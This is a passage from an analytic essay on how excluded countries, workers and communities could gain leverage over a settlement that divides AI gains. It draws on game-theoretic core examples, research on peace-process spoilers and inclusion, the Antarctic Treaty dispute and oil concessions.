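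If a law barred later lawsuits in return for a $2.5 billion reserve for later claimants, the company could pay the first claimants $7.5 billion at the same total cost. Both groups would do better on average, because less money would go to lawyers. But the company and the first claimants would prefer a smaller reserve, so the later claimants would still need a representative who could refuse one that was too small.

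## When states and groups left out can break an agreement

A group with no legal claim may still be able to break a settlement by withholding something the parties need or attacking what they build. Game theory gives a way to calculate how much such a group can demand.

### The core

The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on for its members by acting on its own. In a core division, the shares must add up to everything the players can gain together, and the members of each possible group must get at least as much in total as that group could secure for itself (Narahari 2012, *The Core*).

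Suppose A, B and C can gain 120 from a settlement. A and B could secure 100 without C, but no other pair, and no party alone, could gain anything. A and B must therefore get at least 100 between them, which leaves C with between 0 and 20. If C demands 30, A and B would get only 90, so they do better to go ahead without it.

Now suppose C can resist a deal that leaves it out, cutting A and B's combined gain from 100 to 70. C can then claim up to 50, because A and B would still do no worse than if they excluded C.

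The numbers are the same whether C is a country whose people wrote much of the text that trained the AI models or one that contributed nothing but is good at causing trouble. Whether a settlement needs C's agreement to last depends on C's leverage, not on the merit of its claim. Even then, the core doesn't guarantee C anything, since a division that gives C nothing is in the core in both cases.

A threat to resist also has to be believable. Narahari measures a group's strength by what it can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do, which assumes that C would resist even at its own expense. Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, point out that the core depends on how outsiders are assumed to behave. If C would lose 5 by resisting and gain nothing once A and B had signed, a self-interested C would give up. The pair could then count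 on 100, and C could again claim no more than 20. C's threat is more believable if C would do what it threatens anyway, as a country might if it needed its own AI system.

A and B could also pay to make C harmless. If they could prevent all the damage by spending 10, they would secure 90, and the most C could claim would fall from 50 to 30.

### When a majority can overturn any division

In some games the core is empty. Suppose A, B and C have 120 to divide and any two of them can decide how. The table shows what might happen if they start with equal shares.

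| Proposal | A | B | C | Who can do better together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 40 | A and B |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 0 | B and C |
| Third | 0 | 70 | 50 | A and C |
| Fourth | 55 | 0 | 65 | A and B |

The bargaining can go on forever because no division is stable. For a division to be stable, each of the three pairs would need a combined share of at least 120, or 360 across all three pairs. That sum counts every player twice, so the players' shares would have to total at least 180, but there is only 120 to divide. Abundance alone doesn't help, because if the gain were a thousand times larger, the majority could take a thousand times more.

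If two players can take no more than 80 without the third, the core is no longer empty. Equal shares are then stable, because each pair already gets 80 and can't gain by excluding the third player. This is another reason to combine majority rule with a guaranteed minimum for whoever loses the vote.

An agreement is still possible when the core is empty. Narahari gives two reasons why players might keep to a division that some of them could improve on. They may have signed a contract that they cannot leave without the others' consent, or they may fear what would happen after they broke away. In the table, B gives up 60 for 70 and then ends up with nothing, so a cautious B would have kept the 60.

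### Spoilers in civil wars

Governments have signed dozens of peace agreements that left out an armed group, so civil wars provide some evidence of what excluded parties do. Civil wars are a harsh comparison for AI because the excluded group already has weapons and is already fighting.

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000) defines "spoilers" as leaders and parties who believe a peace threatens their power, outlook or interests and use violence to undermine it, and compares several cases from the 1990s. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of a 1992 election, and about 300,000 people died when the war resumed. In Rwanda, extremists who opposed a peace agreement launched a genocide in 1994 that killed more than 800,000 people in under three months. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO threatened to return to war, but it disarmed and accepted losing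 an election after the United Nations met its costly demands.

Savimbi's movement signed the agreement and then broke it. Including a group does not ensure that it will comply, and Stedman warns that a group may sign only to gain time to prepare to fight.

Stedman also argues that the right response depends on what the spoiler wants. A group that wants safety for its followers or a limited share of power may stop fighting if it gets them. Some groups ask for more whenever they risk little by asking, so the other parties have to combine concessions with firm limits. Others want total power, and no share will satisfy them. The calculation of C's share assumes that C would settle for some share, which would not be true of a group like this.

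These groups are easier to classify afterwards than in advance, since a movement that made peace looks as though it had limited aims all along. Stedman's main finding, which he calls provisional, is that spoilers fail when outside powers have a coherent plan for protecting the peace. The United Nations usually had this job in the 1990s, but it would have a much harder time protecting an AI settlement from the United States or China, since both can veto Security Council action.

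### Whether partial agreements last

In *Partial Peace* (2008), Desirée Nilsson, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, tested the common belief that a peace agreement should include every armed group. She examined 82 agreements in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004, and counted peace as having failed if fighting killed at least 25 people in a year.

When an agreement left out at least one rebel group, the risk of fighting somewhere in the conflict was 84 per cent higher than when it included them all. But the risk that the signatories would fight each other showed no statistically significant difference. In Colombia, for example, the rebel group EPL made peace with the government in 1991. Fighting between them did not reach 25 deaths in a year again until 2004, although two larger groups, FARC and ELN, kept fighting throughout.

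Nilsson's explanation is that the signatories know which groups are excluded, expect them to keep fighting, and sign only if the agreement is worth having anyway.

The higher overall risk partly reflects wars that never stopped. In Colombia, the overall peace counted as failing immediately because FARC and ELN had not signed. The result also loses statistical significance in one analysis that measures the number of parties differently.

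The finding about signatories is uncertain because it is based on only 29 failures. Nilsson's published figures are compatible with exclusion reducing the signatories' risk by about 60 per cent or raising it by more than a third. The estimate is even less precise for cases in which the excluded group was actually fighting, where the signatories' risk could have more than doubled. The study supports the view that partial agreements can last, but it doesn't establish that leaving groups out is harmless to those who sign.

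Signing did seem to matter for the groups themselves. Nilsson estimated that a rebel group that signed would stay at peace for about eight years, compared with about two for one that did not. However, groups that were already tired of fighting may have been more willing to sign.

### Including people without weapons

Peace talks can also include unarmed groups, such as churches, trade unions and women's organisations. These groups are more like the workers and communities that an AI settlement might leave out. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) found that agreements lasted longer when they included such groups, especially alongside political parties. According to a summary published by Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, 28 of the 83 agreements in the study included civil society, and these had a 64 per cent lower risk of fighting between signatories.

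The groups counted as "included" ranged from those that took part in the formal negotiations to those only mentioned in a clause calling for their involvement later. Political parties also took part in 22 of the 28 agreements, so it is hard to separate the effect of parties from that of civil society.

A later study, *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (Krause, Krause and Bränfors, 2018), analysed 82 agreements in 42 conflicts from 1989 to 2011 and did not find the same benefit. Including civil society made no significant difference in the main analysis, and was associated with a shorter peace when every control variable was added. The two studies measure slightly different things, since Krause and colleagues also counted fighting by armed groups that had not signed.

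They did find that the risk of renewed fighting was at least 90 per cent lower when women had signed the agreement as delegates of a government, a rebel group or civil society. They suggest that these women passed information between the talks and women's groups outside, and that the groups helped produce better terms and later pressed leaders to carry them out. This is plausible, but those conflicts may have been easier to settle in the first place. The 13 agreements women signed came from only six peace processes, too few to test that possibility statistically.

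That doubt applies to all these studies. Suppose there are 40 conflicts, of which 20 are easy to settle and 20 are hard. Peace lasts in 80 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, whoever takes part in the talks. If mediators manage to include civil society in 15 easy conflicts and 5 hard ones, peace will last in 14 of those 20 and in 10 of the other 20. Inclusion would appear to raise the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, even though it had no effect.

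Researchers can adjust for how long and how deadly a war was, as Nilsson's 2012 study did. They can less easily adjust for a president's private willingness to compromise, which could both open the talks to more people and make the peace last.

Unarmed groups may also need leverage to join peace talks. Nilsson and Svensson (2023), in *Pushing the doors open*, studied peacemaking in Africa and the Americas month by month from 1989 to 2018. Protests by civil society made unarmed groups more likely to be included in the talks, but efforts to build trust through dialogue had no such effect. Part of the apparent benefit of including these groups could therefore come from the strength that helped them get included. A movement that can organize large protests can also punish leaders who go back to war, whether or not it signed the agreement. Nilsson (2026), in *Impact of civil society on peace agreements*,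 still lists the causes of inclusion among the questions that need more research.

Including a group in negotiations probably does little if the group has no influence over them. Inclusive Peace (2021), an organisation that advises on peace talks, concluded from 40 case studies that the influence of the groups included mattered more than their number. For an AI settlement, this evidence supports giving workers or poor countries a real part in drafting the terms rather than inviting many of them to observe, but it is too weak to show how much longer the settlement would last.

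### Malaysia's challenge to the Antarctic Treaty

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and set aside their disputes over territory. Other countries could join, but they got a vote only if they carried out substantial research there. By late 1983, sixteen countries had votes, and they were negotiating rules for mining.

Malaysia objected and put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly, as The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* reported that October. The treaty countries replied that they were acting as trustees for mankind. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984), Malaysia's delegate answered that "trustees cannot be self-appointed" and should have no material interest in the property. UN membership had nearly doubled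 since 1959, so many countries had been given no chance to help write the treaty.

The delegate from Antigua and Barbuda proposed keeping the Antarctic Treaty but adding representatives from every region of the world. A tax on fishing, and later on mining, would pay for environmental protection and development. He also complained that every country capable of joining a scramble for Antarctica already belonged to the treaty, while poor countries had no say in it. His complaint about justice was fair, but it also explains why the treaty countries could refuse, since Antigua and Barbuda had no ships or research stations to disrupt their plans.

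Malaysia dropped its proposal for a UN committee on Antarctica after other countries opposed it. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the treaty countries to invite the UN Secretary-General to all their meetings, including the mining talks, but it had no way to make them comply. *No consensus on Antarctica* records the vote as 100 to none, with 10 abstentions.

The treaty countries did give more governments a vote. Brazil and India received theirs in September 1983, just before the first UN debate, and China followed in 1985. By the end of 1990 there were 26 voting members. The newcomers could send their own expeditions, and admitting them deprived Malaysia of powerful allies. Countries that had joined without a vote could observe the meetings from 1983 and, later, the mining talks. According to a United Nations record from 1993, the treaty countries had by then also begun inviting some UN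 agencies.

The treaty countries finished a convention on mining in 1988. A hundred votes at the UN had failed to change it, but it never took effect because Australia and France, two members whose approval it needed, turned against it in 1989. In 1991 the treaty countries agreed to ban mining instead. Malaysia's campaign may have made dividing up the continent's minerals more embarrassing, but environmental opposition inside Australia and France was probably more important.

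Malaysia wanted a share of any mining revenue and a say in the rules. It got neither, but the mining ban kept others from taking the minerals. Beck concludes in *Antarctica and the United Nations* that the campaign, which lasted until 2005, ended up mainly reaffirming the treaty system. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 without voting rights.

### How oil concessions came undone

Countries with oil had something foreign companies needed. In 1901 the Shah of Persia granted William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, the right to look for oil in most of the country for 60 years. D'Arcy promised £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of the yearly net profits, and the people living above the oil had no part in the deal.

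A later shah cancelled the concession in 1932 and signed a new one with D'Arcy's successor company the next year. In 1951 the Iranian parliament nationalised the industry. Other oil-producing countries also demanded better terms, and by the end of 1950 Saudi Arabia was receiving half the profits from its oil.

The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Suppose a company has to spend $10 billion to develop an oil field, which will then earn $30 billion and cost $5 billion to run. Before it invests, the company will insist on keeping at least $15 billion to cover its costs, so the government can get no more than $15 billion. Once the company has spent the $10 billion, it does better to stay as long as it keeps more than the $5 billion in running costs, so the government can demand almost $25 billion. A company that foresees this may refuse to invest,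 which is why it asks for a contract lasting decades. The contract protects the company only to the extent that something makes the government keep it.

Owning the wells did not give Iran enough leverage in 1951. Foreign companies controlled most of the tankers and sales networks, and they could pump more oil in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. They boycotted Iranian oil, and output fell from about 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. The United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953. The next year, a group of foreign companies began operating the industry and agreed to give Iran half the profits.

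By the 1970s, oil-producing countries had more trained engineers and more potential buyers, and the world had less spare oil. Iraq, Libya and Venezuela nationalised foreign companies' operations, and Saudi Arabia had bought out its American partners by 1980. These changes transferred money and control from companies to governments. Oil workers and other citizens gained only what those governments chose to share.

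### What excluded groups can withhold from AI companies

The value of something a group can withhold depends on how easily others can replace it. Narahari illustrates this with gloves that are worth money only in pairs. Two people each own a left glove and three each own a right glove. In the only division in the core, the owners of left gloves get everything, because any owner of a right glove who asked for a share would lose the sale to someone else. The result would reverse if there were three left gloves and two right ones.

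Countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry are like the owners of the scarce gloves. The Netherlands, for example, has more leverage than many larger countries because a Dutch company, ASML, builds chip-making machines. The country would struggle to use all of that leverage, though, because ASML depends on American parts and the United States could retaliate.

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and some chip-making equipment. In 2025 it restricted exports of several, then suspended its broadest controls after the United States agreed to relax some of its own measures. Other countries have deposits, but they would need years to build enough mines and refineries to replace Chinese supplies.

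Towns that could host a data centre are usually in a weaker position, because a company can choose among many sites. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre. The developer went ahead outside the city limits and changed the cooling system so it would not need the city's water. A town has more leverage if it controls something scarce, such as a spare grid connection, or if neighbouring towns also refuse.

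Once a data centre is built, its host government may have less leverage over the AI company than oil producers had over the oil companies that invested in them. The company cannot move the buildings and power lines, but its chips lose much of their value within a few years, and it can copy its AI model to another country. A government that seized the data centre could be left with ageing chips and no access to the next model. Host countries therefore have more reason than the oil producers had to ask for good terms before construction begins.

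Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help excluded countries by raising what they can earn on their own. In the example with A, B and C, suppose C could now earn 15 by itself using such a model. A settlement in the core would have to give C at least 15, whereas before it could have left C with nothing. Developers cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, but they can stop releasing new ones. C would also still need chips and electricity to run the model.

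Some workers have leverage because they can stop work that nobody else can do. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and their next contract included a large pay rise and limits on automation. A translator in Manila has far less leverage, because her customers can switch to an AI system the same day.

Citizens of a democracy can vote for a government that taxes AI companies or takes a share of them. This leverage doesn't depend on having a job or owning anything scarce, but it requires organisation. Most Americans supported the idea behind the Sanders bill, yet the bill had no cosponsor when it was introduced.

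### Whether advanced AI could remove this leverage

Workers could lose their leverage first, because replacing their labour is a large part of what AI companies sell. Suppose a company and its staff earn 100 together, and the company could earn 40 without them. The staff can then claim up to 60. If better AI lets the company earn 95 without them, they can claim no more than 5, even though they need the money as much as before.

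Suppliers of chips and minerals would probably keep their bargaining power for longer. AI systems might help engineers design new chip-making machines or find substitutes for rare metals, but companies would still have to build factories, test materials and train or automate a workforce. How long this would take is very uncertain. If it took ten years, the Netherlands, which supplies chip-making machines, could bargain for most of that time, though its position would weaken as the new factories neared completion.

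Advanced AI could also make it cheaper to protect a settlement from outsiders. In the example with A and B, protection cost 10 and reduced the most C could claim from 50 to 30. If the cost fell to 1, C could claim no more than 21. But outsiders may have capable AI systems too, and an economy that runs on AI will depend heavily on electricity and computing, which they could disrupt, so it isn't clear which side would gain more.

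Voters could lose some influence even if the law did not change. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages needs people to work. One that gets most of it from a few AI companies, as some governments now do from oil, may find it easier to ignore the public. Citizens who wanted a lasting share of AI gains would have good reason to secure it while the government still depended on their taxes.

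Countries with temporary leverage could also try to trade it for lasting power, such as a veto over changes to the settlement, rather than for payments that could stop. But a veto would protect the Netherlands only if stronger countries still respected it once they no longer needed Dutch help.
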